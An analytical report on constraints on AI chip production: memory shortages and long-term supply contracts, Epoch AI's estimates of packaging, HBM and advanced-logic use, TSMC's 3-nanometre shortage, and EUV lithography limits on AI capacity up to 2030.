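Large customers now secure memory through long-term agreements. SK hynix has signed these with 14 major customers, including the biggest cloud companies, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts usually last five years, with deposits and an agreed price range. SK hynix describes its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes volumes it is still negotiating.

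Micron's agreements are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer must pay for the agreed quantity even if it no longer wants the chips. They also set a minimum and a maximum price. If a contract set a range of $20 to $50 for a chip, the customer would pay $50 when the market price was $60, and $20 when it was $10. Micron said in June that even its minimum prices would give it higher margins than the best quarter of any earlier boom.

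Micron's first 16 agreements with customers guaranteed it at least $100 billion in revenue, and the customers backed them with $22 billion in financial commitments, including about $18 billion in cash deposits. By October, Micron had 26 agreements and $32 billion in commitments. It expects the contracts to account for more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Epoch AI noted that some buyers have even offered to pay for SK hynix's production lines.

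TrendForce estimates that price ceilings now apply to nearly half of all DRAM purchases. These ceilings protect the cloud companies that signed early and leave other buyers to compete for the remaining chips. They also give protected customers good reason to take every chip they are entitled to, since they may be paying less than the market price.

Smaller AI companies are at a disadvantage because few of them can pay deposits or commit to purchases five years ahead. They can still rent accelerators from cloud companies that have contracts, so they probably experience the shortage mostly as higher rents and longer waits. There is little public data on how many have had to scale back.

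### Who goes without

The shortage has hit phone makers hard. The market-research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026, Herbst reports. Apple reportedly raised the starting prices of its iPhone 18 Pro phones by $100, then ordered fewer parts for them. Phone makers' memory allocations remain tight even though they are producing fewer phones, because memory makers keep moving capacity to servers, according to TrendForce research in 蘇 (2026), *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*.

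Samsung both supplies memory and uses it in its own phones. Its memory business had revenue of 140.7 trillion won in the third quarter, while its phone and network business had an operating loss of 600 billion won (박, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, 2026).

PC makers have so far received the quantities they agreed for 2026, but TrendForce warns that their supply may shrink in 2027. The big three are also cutting back on the older kinds of DRAM used in televisions and home networking equipment. That leaves the makers of those products heavily dependent on smaller Taiwanese suppliers, while trade rules keep some Chinese memory out of other markets.

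In June 2026, US trade associations for carmakers, medical device makers, telecoms companies and retailers asked the Trump administration to address the shortage. Some automotive customers have long-term agreements with Micron, so car companies aren't all in the same position.

Module makers buy memory chips and assemble them into the sticks and drives that go into computers. Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, said its contracts no longer brought in enough chips, so it had to buy on the spot market, where chips for immediate delivery cost 30% to 50% more. Yet Team Group had a record quarter, and its gross margin rose to 49.3%. A module maker can sell stock it bought before a price rise at the new price, so a shortage can greatly increase its profits even while it struggles to get enough chips.

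### When new supply arrives

SK hynix plans to have its M15X factory at full capacity by the end of 2026, mainly to make HBM4. It expects to spend considerably more in 2027 than this year, including on bringing the first factory at its Yongin site into production. Micron's first new Idaho factory should start producing wafers in mid-2027 and the second in late 2028. Micron expects its DRAM expansion in Japan to start in the second half of 2028 and its first New York factory in 2030.

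The first wafers won't relieve the shortage immediately. *Micron* (Liang, 2026) reported in September that the company's executives thought meaningful new supply might not start arriving until 2028.

Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last, and most public ones come from companies that sell memory. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects "greater tightness" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026).

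| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | October 2026 | Shortage lasts through 2030 | Sells memory | Nam |
| Samsung | October 2026 | Shortage worsens in 2027 | Sells memory, also buys it for phones | 박 |
| Micron | Around 1 October 2026 | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026, with no date for balance | Sells memory | Slashdot |
| Team Group | November 2026 | Worst period lasts until mid-2027, balance in late 2028 at the earliest | Buys chips and sells modules | Herbst |
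| TrendForce | November 2026 | Price rises slow to 0–5% a quarter in late 2027 | Sells market research | EconoTimes |
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Sells market research | EconoTimes |

Memory makers benefit when customers believe their shortage forecasts, because a customer who expects a shortage until 2030 is more likely to sign a five-year contract and pay a deposit. SK hynix has forecast longer and broader shortages over time. In October 2025 it expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). A year later it forecast a shortage of memory in general through 2030.

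The company could still be right despite its interest, and its 2025 forecast has held up so far. The research firms don't directly contradict it either. Prices can level off because contracts cap them or because phone makers can't pay more, even while memory makers still ration chips.

### Are the makers holding back supply?

Three companies dominate DRAM, and the industry's shipments grew only about 4% in a year of soaring prices, so it is easy to understand why people suspect the companies of holding back supply. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) to shareholders for 2026. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported on 27 October that manufacturers were still restricting shipments. Its unnamed industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for the next two to three quarters.

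One day later, SK hynix forecast that its DRAM shipments would rise by about 25% in the fourth quarter, after a rise of about 10% in the third. A company trying to restrict supply would be unlikely to plan such an increase. TrendForce also expects the industry's shipments to keep growing. Han's sources may have been describing the supply that reaches smaller buyers, which could shrink sharply while total output grows.

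The 4% figure is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because a maker could use all its wafers and improve its technology while its shipments barely grew. In the earlier example, moving ten more wafers to HBM cut total output from 90 units to 83. If better processes put 12% more bits on every wafer, output would rise to about 93 units, 4% more than at the start.

It is harder to rule out that memory makers are holding back on new factories. Each company earns more if its competitors don't expand, and losses in 2023 gave each a reason to be cautious without any secret agreement. But Micron has raised its spending plans for 2027, mainly to open clean-room space from late 2028, and SK hynix is also increasing its investment. The evidence points more to companies having waited too long to build than to companies refusing to build now.

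### How much of the demand is real?

Rationing encourages customers to order more than they need. A company that needs 100 chips and expects to receive half of what it orders will order 200. If every customer does this, a supplier that could meet 90% of their real needs will receive orders for more than twice its capacity. SK hynix says its customers want more than double what it can supply, but that number alone doesn't show how large the shortage is.

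In October 2025, SK hynix said OpenAI's request for the Stargate data-centre project was more than twice the world's HBM capacity, measured in wafers, as The Korea Times reported in *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). The request came under a letter of intent, which is a much weaker commitment than a purchase contract. According to CSIS, OpenAI also reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output, though the actual volume could be much lower.

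Some purchases of ordinary DRAM also appear to be precautionary. TrendForce expects PC makers to keep buying actively despite weak laptop sales because they fear a shortage in 2027. US cloud companies ordered more server memory after negotiating their long-term agreements, though they may simply need it for the CPUs that run AI agents.

Deposits and take-or-pay terms make false orders expensive. Some customers are also changing their products to cope with the shortage. SK hynix confirmed that customers were choosing HBM stacks with fewer layers to spread a limited supply over more accelerators, which a company that was only hoarding would have no reason to do. HBM is also hard to resell, because each customer must approve it for a particular product. Over-ordering is therefore more likely to have inflated demand for ordinary DRAM than for HBM, although the two compete for the same wafers.

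### Will it end in a glut?

Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. In May 2026, he warned that memory booms have always ended once such supply arrives. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (CSIS, September 2026) also identifies overcapacity as a risk.

A rough calculation suggests that a glut before 2029 would take either a severe slowdown in AI spending or a shortage that consists largely of inflated orders. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028. At 22% a year, supply would be 49% higher after two years. Suppose data centres account for 70% of demand and all other demand stays flat. If real demand is now 10% above supply, supply would catch up by the end of 2028 only if data-centre demand grew by no more than about 23% a year. If real demand is 30% above supply, the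 limit would be about 10%. SK hynix, by comparison, cites a forecast that the market for AI data-centre infrastructure will grow by around 40% a year until 2030.

SK hynix argues that more investment and factories don't necessarily mean more supply, because HBM needs more resources and new processes add fewer bits than they used to. That is true while AI demand lasts. If demand fell, makers could reverse the shift to HBM that worsened the shortage. Moving wafers back to ordinary DRAM would yield about three times as many bits per wafer, which would worsen any glut.

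Long-term agreements could soften such a fall. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that for now they are replacing the cycle of boom and bust. But Micron expects only a little over a third of its revenue to come from them, and they have not yet gone through a downturn, when customers who owed far more than the market price would press to renegotiate.

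Better data on factories and inventories would help distinguish between these explanations.

| Evidence | Deliberate restraint | Inflated orders | Real shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory makers' factories | Usable space or tools stand idle | Run at full capacity | Run at full capacity |
| Memory makers' stocks | Rise while customers wait | Stay low until customers cancel | Stay low |
| Customers' stocks | Stay low | Grow faster than the number of servers they install | Stay low |
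| When prices start to fall | Makers cut output | Customers cancel and sell their stocks | Phone and PC makers buy more |

Companies publish the total value of their inventories, but rarely how many memory chips they hold or how fully they use their factories. Spot prices are easier to follow. Hoarders who decided to sell would do so on the spot market first, so the 30% to 50% premium that Team Group described should shrink or disappear before contract prices fall.

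## Which component has held back chip output since 2023

Memory has been the tightest limit for only part of the AI boom. Advanced packaging was scarcest in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM became scarcest during 2025. In 2026, chip designers have also run short of 3-nanometre processor wafers. The best public evidence for the period up to the end of 2025 is Epoch AI's estimate of how much of the world's supply of each part went into American AI chips.

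### How Epoch AI counted the parts

Chip companies don't publish how many wafers, packages and memory stacks they use, so Epoch AI worked backwards from sales. It took its own quarterly estimates of accelerator sales for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, then converted them into parts using each chip's size, memory and typical failure rates. For packaging, the formula is

CoWoS wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × share that survive)

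If 16 packages fit on a wafer and 95% of them survive, a designer that sells 950,000 chips has used 62,500 wafers. The formulas for logic and HBM are similar, and they count the good dies and memory stacks that a factory throws away when packaging fails.

Sales figures leave out chips that a company has made but not sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes a later quarterly version of the model, reports that Nvidia alone held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch therefore added estimates of the unfinished and unsold accelerators at Nvidia and AMD, including 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which US export restrictions made unsellable in April 2025.

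Epoch then estimated the world's supply of each component. TSMC reports its revenue for each production process, so dividing by the price of a wafer gives the number of wafers. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers at about $20,000 each, which comes to about 400,000 wafers. Epoch assumes that TSMC has 90% of world capacity, which puts the total at about 445,000. TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so that figure comes from industry reports. Epoch measures HBM in dollars and bases the total on Micron's estimates of the market, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

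The original study assumes that factories make a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before it ships and package them with HBM about 8 weeks before it ships. It therefore compares chips shipped in 2025 with logic made from about September 2024 to August 2025, and with packaging and HBM from about November 2024 to November 2025.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, each time picking a random value within a plausible range for every price, failure rate and time lag. The middle result is the estimate, and the spread of the results shows how far off it could be.

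Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

### What a share of 90% can show

Epoch concluded from these shares that packaging and HBM were the main limits on chip output in 2025. AI chip designers had almost no other buyers left to outbid for either, while other products still used 88% of the logic.

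That conclusion is an inference, because a high share can exist without a shortage. HBM has few uses outside AI, so the same four companies would probably buy about 90% of it even in a glut. Epoch also measures HBM supply by sales, so unsold memory would not be counted. The main evidence that HBM was scarce therefore comes from other facts, such as SK hynix and Micron selling out and customers offering to pay for new production lines. The packaging figure is more informative, because Epoch compares use with capacity, which includes idle lines.

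A low share can be misleading too. Epoch AI notes that TSMC's advanced factories were heavily used in 2024 and 2025, even though AI took little of their output. Outbidding Apple for wafers is easier than waiting for a new factory, but it still takes time and money. The logic figure also combines 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers, so it could hide a shortage of either.

Epoch has published several figures for packaging in 2025: over 90% in the original study, about 87% in the quarterly model, and roughly 80–85% for the later part of the year in its May 2026 post. These figures are more consistent than they seem. In the quarterly model, the share was 99% in the first quarter, then 83%, 86% and 84%, which averages about 87% when weighted by the growing capacity. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the supply figures.

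| Component | Supply in original study | Share used | Supply in quarterly model | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% | About 640,000 wafers | About 87% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | Over 90% | About $35 billion | About 90% |
| Advanced logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% | About 3.8 million wafers | About 10% |

The original study shifted the supply period back into 2024, when capacity was lower. The newer quarterly model's 87% is about 560,000 wafers, which would be 93% of the midpoint of the original range. The newer model also shortens the lag for logic from 16 weeks to 10, because it counts a wafer when TSMC ships it.

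Many of the inputs are themselves estimates. Companies report revenue by division, so Epoch has to use assumed prices and product mixes to infer how many of each chip they sold. This is hardest when a new generation is replacing an old one. Epoch also has to guess what the inventories contain. It doesn't model stocks held for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates how much those two used.

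Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones. In a meaningful fraction of its simulations for the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used more packaging than the world supplied, which is impossible. For the full year, this happened in almost none of the packaging simulations and about 5% of the HBM ones.

Other analysts' estimates are mostly close to Epoch's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch's 187,000. The two differ more on Google. For 2025, Epoch attributes 81,000 wafers to Google's chips, while JP Morgan attributes 96,000 to Broadcom, Google's design partner. Broadcom also designs chips for other customers, which may explain part of the gap.

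### How CoWoS works and why it could expand quickly

The name "chip on wafer on substrate" describes the order of the steps. TSMC starts with a silicon wafer that will become the interposers, prints metal wires on it, and adds vertical copper connections. The wires are much coarser than the features of a modern processor, so older lithography machines can print them.

TSMC then attaches tested processor dies and HBM stacks to the wafer with tiny solder bumps. It fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer to reach the copper connections, and cuts the wafer into separate packages. Each package goes onto a substrate, a small circuit board with wider connections to the rest of the server. Epoch AI estimates that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks in all.

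Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a newer version, CoWoS-L, which puts small silicon bridges only where the dies need dense wiring. This makes larger packages practical, but yields were low until a design change in late 2024. Epoch puts the price at about $17,000 per wafer, compared with $12,000 for the older CoWoS-S. In mid-2025, stocks of CoWoS-S were reportedly building up while CoWoS-L was still in short supply, so a single figure for packaging hides both the surplus and the shortage.

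Total capacity grew about fivefold in two years:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

Patel attributes the speed to the simplicity of the process. A packaging line takes less time to set up than a chip factory, which takes two to three years just to build. It also costs less. TSMC is spending 70–80% of its 2026 investment budget on advanced processes and only 10–20% on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined.

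TSMC can also send packaging work to other companies. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, reports that companies such as ASE and Amkor have taken on this work before, and that Nvidia turned to Amkor for H200s bound for China. It also reports that Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB, to different degrees. HBM buyers have no comparable alternative, because only three companies make HBM and each needs new clean rooms to expand much.

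### From packaging to memory

Epoch's quarterly figures start in 2024, but packaging was probably the main limit in 2023 too, when TSMC had only a fraction of its later capacity. The shortage was worst around the end of 2024. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, before new lines brought the share down.

Their share of HBM, by contrast, rose from 64% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025, 92% in the third and 97% in the fourth.

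The HBM market and CoWoS capacity both nearly doubled in 2025, so slow growth in HBM supply cannot be the whole explanation. Demand for memory grew faster than demand for packaging because each new chip carried more memory. Between 2024 and 2025, the four designers' spending on HBM rose 2.6-fold, while their spending on packaging roughly doubled. Their HBM purchases outgrew the market because they took over supply that had gone to other customers, especially after US export controls closed the Chinese market. By the end of 2025 they were buying almost all the HBM produced, so their purchases have since been able to grow only about as fast as production.

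Nvidia gained the most. Its share of the world's HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, while its share of CoWoS rose only from 53% to 59%.

The cost of the parts rose with the amount of memory. Epoch AI gives these totals for the four designers:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 60% |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 16% |
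| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 13% |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 10% |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | |

HBM accounted for nearly two-thirds of the $30 billion increase. Memory's quarterly share of the total rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rise is clear if only the price of memory is uncertain, since the likely ranges are then 48–56% and 60–67%. It is less certain if every other cost is also wrong in the least favourable direction, because the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap.

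Packaging made up less than a fifth of the total cost when it was holding back production, so a component's share of the cost did not show whether it was the bottleneck.

### The 3-nanometre shortage of 2026

AI chips put little pressure on capacity at TSMC's newest factories until 2025, partly because most of these chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell, used the older 5-nanometre family of processes. Apple and other phone and PC companies took most of the 3-nanometre wafers. In 2026 the main AI chips all moved to 3 nanometres within a short time, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. The CPUs and many of the networking chips in the same servers also use 3 nanometres.

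In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's 10–12% because they leave out 5-nanometre wafers and include CPUs and networking chips. AI's share of advanced logic has therefore risen less steeply than it would appear from comparing the two.

TSMC was slow to prepare for the AI boom. Its annual investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the boom began. It now lacks clean-room space, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for the next two years. In the meantime, TSMC is getting more output from its existing factories. Chiam and colleagues forecast that its 3-nanometre lines would run at over 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was moving some production steps to other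 factories.

On TSMC's July earnings call, an analyst said that investors assumed demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30–50% above what the company could supply, and asked if the real gap was larger. C.C. Wei declined to give a number but called it "a very big gap". He also said that customers' combined forecasts overstate demand, so TSMC makes its own estimate. The company has since sent teams to check on construction and power supply at American data centres, and Wei reported in October that the results were good, according to 张. This makes it less likely that customers are stockpiling chips they cannot use.

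TSMC usually stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but Wei said it was making an exception for 3 nanometres. Factories are due in Arizona in 2027 and Tainan in 2028. TSMC is also building another in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and plans one in Japan for 2028.

Output is already rising. The 3-nanometre process brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30% in the second. Total revenue grew by 16% over the same period, so 3-nanometre revenue must have risen by about 28%. Revenue from 5 nanometres was roughly flat, as expected while TSMC converts 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work.

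Phone makers could release more wafers for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin processors. High memory prices make this more likely, because they reduce phone sales. But those processors would need 5.6 million more stacks of HBM, at eight stacks each.

### How Nvidia reserved its supply

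Nvidia has most of the 3-nanometre wafers because it ordered them before its rivals did. According to SemiAnalysis figures discussed in Patel's March 2026 interview, Nvidia will have over 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. If AI as a whole takes 86% of that capacity, other AI chip designers will share about 16%.

Patel says Nvidia told TSMC early how much it wanted and offered orders that it could not cancel or return, possibly with deposits. It also checked that its other suppliers could keep up, including memory and circuit board makers. These commitments gave TSMC a reason to reserve capacity for Nvidia while Google and Amazon were asking for less, partly because some of their chips were late. In March 2026, Patel put Nvidia's long-term supply contracts at $90 billion and said the company was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers.

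Google was late to secure enough chip production. According to Patel, its planned TPU output rose several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely because it had agreed to sell about a million TPUs to the AI company Anthropic. Demand for Google's own Gemini models then rose sharply, but when Google asked TSMC for more chips, TSMC said it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Google has had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia's GPUs instead.

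Patel built this account from supply-chain data and calls it his own narrative. It also leaves out some of TSMC's preferences. Patel says the company favours CPU orders over AI chip orders because it expects CPU demand to be steadier. Early orders still seem the best explanation for Nvidia's lead, since TSMC would have little reason to depend so heavily on one customer if others had made the same commitments in time.

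### Several shortages at once

Analysts disagree about which part was the main limit in 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues said it was chip factories, with 3-nanometre wafers one of the biggest constraints and memory next. They described CoWoS packaging as "tight but easing". In May, Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. In July, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", which suggests that packaging was still a constraint.

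Packaging capacity stayed scarce partly because packages are getting larger. 张 reported in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the size of the largest single die, or about 4,300 square millimetres. A standard wafer has room for at most 16 of these, and fewer in practice because it is round. TSMC is developing packages 14 times the size of the largest die, and at most five of those would fit. The number of packages therefore grows more slowly than the number of wafers. Wei also said in July that testing machines were in short supply.

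TSMC also has little reason to expand packaging far ahead of processor wafer production because, as Chiam and colleagues point out, extra CoWoS lines would stand idle without enough wafers to fill them. When a supplier plans this way, several parts can stay scarce at the same time, and extra supply of any one adds only a few chips before another runs out.

The companies can also face different limits at the same time. Suppose one designer has reserved enough processor wafers for 5 million chips but only enough memory for 3 million, while another has wafers for 3 million and memory for 5 million. Together they have parts for 8 million chips, but they can make only 6 million. They cannot easily trade parts, because each processor die has its owner's design printed on it and each customer must approve its own memory. Long-term contracts make these mismatches more likely, since companies reserve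 the parts from separate suppliers years before they know exactly what they will need.

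## Factories, lithography machines, electricity and money as limits up to 2030

Shortages last longest in the parts of the supply chain that take longest to expand. Most data centres take a year or two to build. A new chip factory takes more than twice as long, and it needs EUV lithography machines, whose only maker is also struggling to meet demand. In March 2026, Patel predicted that clean-room space would limit AI chip output in 2026 and 2027, and that EUV machines would become the limit in 2028 or 2029. Others think electricity or money will run short first.

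### How long expansion takes

The lead times below come mostly from an analysis by Epoch AI that uses data up to mid-2025.

| Project | Typical time | Examples and details |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 years | xAI built its Colossus site in 122 days |
| Data centre of a gigawatt or more | 1–3 years | Meta's Hyperion site may take 4–5 years |
| Large power plant | 2–3 years | Large US plants have taken 2–6 years |
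| New machines in an existing chip factory | About 2 years | Delivery alone takes 12–18 months |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Construction takes 2.5–3 years of this |

There is no typical time for connecting a site to the electricity grid, because it depends on the local network and how many other projects are waiting. The wait for EUV machines is now longer than the table suggests. By July 2026, customers had booked nearly all of ASML's output through 2027, according to a report on Euronext, so a new buyer would probably have had to wait until 2028.

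Clean rooms are the first limit in Patel's sequence because memory makers and TSMC were slow to build new factories. Some companies have found ways around the lack of space, as Micron did by buying a factory in Taiwan from a maker of older kinds of chips. Elon Musk plans a factory in Texas called Terafab, which aims to make a million wafers a month, more than any existing factory. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but doubts that a newcomer could quickly develop a production process to run in it.

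Most of the new buildings will open in 2027 and 2028, so chipmakers will need to fill them with machines at about the same time. Other toolmakers, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, are expanding too, and their machines have simpler supply chains than ASML's.

### How many machines a gigawatt takes

Patel's estimate starts from the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips: about 55,000 at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM. A 3-nanometre wafer has around 70 patterned layers, about 20 of which need EUV. A machine makes one pass each time it prints one layer across a whole wafer.

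- 3-nanometre wafers: 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes
- All the wafers together: about 2 million passes
- One machine in a year: 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime ≈ 590,000 passes
- Machines per gigawatt: 2 million / 590,000 ≈ 3.4, which Patel rounds up to 3.5

The DRAM and 5-nanometre wafers account for the other 900,000 passes, or about five per wafer. Memory therefore takes around 40% of the EUV work, and memory makers will compete with TSMC for the same machines.

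Patel counted 250 to 300 EUV machines already in use. Adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and then gradually more each year, up to 100 in 2030, gives about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of yearly output, the ceiling is 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if every machine is used only for AI. Output in 2030 would be a little lower, since machines that arrive during the year run for only part of it.

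OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year, which is about a quarter of the ceiling. Musk has talked of 100 gigawatts a year. If Google and Anthropic each wanted as much as Altman, the four together would need 256 gigawatts a year. That total is already above the ceiling, though it reflects ambitions rather than orders.

The price of lithography machines does not limit the growth of AI capacity. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of AI capacity costs around $50 billion. Paying twice the usual price for the machines would add only about 2% to the total.

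### What today's equipment could make

The same method gives a ceiling for each type of equipment in use now.

| Input | Current world supply | Needed per gigawatt | Yearly ceiling if AI took everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers | About 1.6 million a year | 55,000 | 29 GW |
| EUV machines | 250–300 | 3.5 | 71–86 GW |
| DRAM wafers | About 27 million a year | 170,000 | 159 GW |

The 3-nanometre figure is somewhat out of date because it is four times Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's output in the fourth quarter of 2025. The DRAM figure follows from the CSIS report that 900,000 wafers a month would be about 40% of world output.

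Patel estimates the AI capacity added in 2026 at 20 to 30 gigawatts. Making the chips for it would occupy 70 to 105 EUV machines, at most about 40% of those in use, which supports the view that EUV is not yet the limit. 3-nanometre capacity is a much tighter limit. AI output can exceed it for now only because much of the supply is still Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use the 5-nanometre family.

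Phones, PCs and ordinary servers already use most of the DRAM, so the memory ceiling is less generous than it looks. At the 2026 rate, AI chips need 3.4 to 5.1 million DRAM wafers a year, or 13% to 19% of the total. At 100 gigawatts a year they would need 17 million, or 63% of today's output. Cutting other uses would not free nearly enough. Chiam and colleagues calculated that halving sales of consumer devices would release about 14% of the DRAM the world uses in 2026, enough for roughly 20 gigawatts. So AI cannot reach 100 gigawatts a year without many more memory factories or chips that need less memory.

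Patel's figure of 170,000 wafers probably includes the ordinary DRAM in the servers as well as the HBM. At the rate Chiam and colleagues give, 55,000 3-nanometre wafers would make at most 350,000 Rubin processors, with about 100 million gigabytes of HBM. At HBM3's density, and if a quarter of the dies are lost, that much HBM would take only about 95,000 wafers. The rest would be for memory attached to CPUs. Chiam and colleagues report that each of Nvidia's new Vera CPUs comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor.

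### ASML's plans

ASML has raised its production plans since Patel's estimate. In April 2026, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 standard EUV machines that year and at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) was planning about 65 for 2026 and 30% more for 2027, and it was looking into another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts this to 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

In October, ASML said its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). It is now considering a capacity increase of more than 30% for 2028, and some customers have shown interest in machines for 2029 and 2030. Customers also keep raising their forecasts (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

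Patel had expected ASML to make only slightly more than 100 machines a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. If ASML carries out its plan for 2028, it will pass that number two years early. But the effect on the ceiling is fairly small because most of the machines running in 2030 will have been delivered in earlier years. If ASML made 110 a year from 2028 onwards, the world would have 730 to 780 machines by the end of 2030, enough for about 210 to 220 gigawatts. If output kept growing by 30% a year, there would be 840 to 890 machines, enough for about 240 to 255 gigawatts.

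The difficulty of making the machines explains Patel's caution. Inside each one, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin, which give off extreme-ultraviolet light. A series of nearly perfect mirrors, made by the German company Zeiss, directs the light onto the wafer. Patel estimates that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the mirrors. The wafer and the patterned stencil accelerate in opposite directions at up to nine times the acceleration of gravity, yet successive layers must line up to within about 3 nanometres. Each machine is so large that ASML takes it apart for shipping and spends months rebuilding and testing it at the customer's factory.

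ASML expects to manage the planned expansion without new clean-room space, according to the summary in Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That doesn't address Patel's main doubt, which is whether thousands of specialised suppliers can keep up.

EUV machines are still more likely to become the limit in 2028 than in 2027. The shortfall that ASML reported suggests this could happen as early as 2027, sooner than Patel predicted. But chipmakers have good reason to order early and to order extra, and some of the machines they want for 2027 may have to wait until the factories that will house them are finished.

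### How firm is the 200-gigawatt ceiling?

The ceiling changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below starts from Patel's 700 machines.

| Assumption changed | Machines per gigawatt | Yearly ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 200 GW |
| Half the machines serve AI | 3.5 | 100 GW |
| Each machine averages 100 wafers an hour | 2.6 | 270 GW |
| Each machine averages 230 wafers an hour | 1.1 | 610 GW |
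| Memory needs no EUV | 2.1 | 330 GW |
| Half serve AI, at 100 wafers an hour | 2.6 | 130 GW |

Speed matters most, but published figures for it differ widely. ASML says its current machine can process 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's 75. Patel doesn't explain the difference, but older machines are slower, and ASML's rated speeds probably assume a lower dose of light than many factories use.

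World chip output in 2025 offers a rough check on Patel's figure. If all 3.8 million advanced logic wafers needed 20 EUV passes and all 27 million DRAM wafers needed five, the total would be about 210 million passes. Spread over 275 machines running 90% of the time, that is about 97 wafers an hour per machine. This estimate is too high for DRAM, since many DRAM lines use little or no EUV, but it also leaves out some uses of EUV, including research. If the average machine could process 230 wafers an hour, more than half the world's EUV capacity would have been idle while chipmakers were ordering more machines. Patel's figure is therefore much closer to actual practice than the rated speed is.

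Patel left out future improvements in machine speed to keep the calculation simple. ASML plans a machine for around 2028 that processes 260 wafers an hour, and expects to reach 330 in 2031. Chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they already have, often with new software that takes effect almost at once. ASML (2026) reports that customers are buying whatever upgrades they can, and expects its revenue from upgrades and servicing to grow by more than 30% in 2026.

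New methods could also reduce the number of EUV passes. ASML's High NA machines, which print finer patterns, can replace three EUV exposures with one for some layers. Intel now uses them in production. Memory makers are working on 3D DRAM, which would stack memory cells within a single die and store far more bits per EUV pass, but it is not due until the end of the decade or later. Their current plans still use EUV, so the 330 gigawatts in the table is an upper limit.

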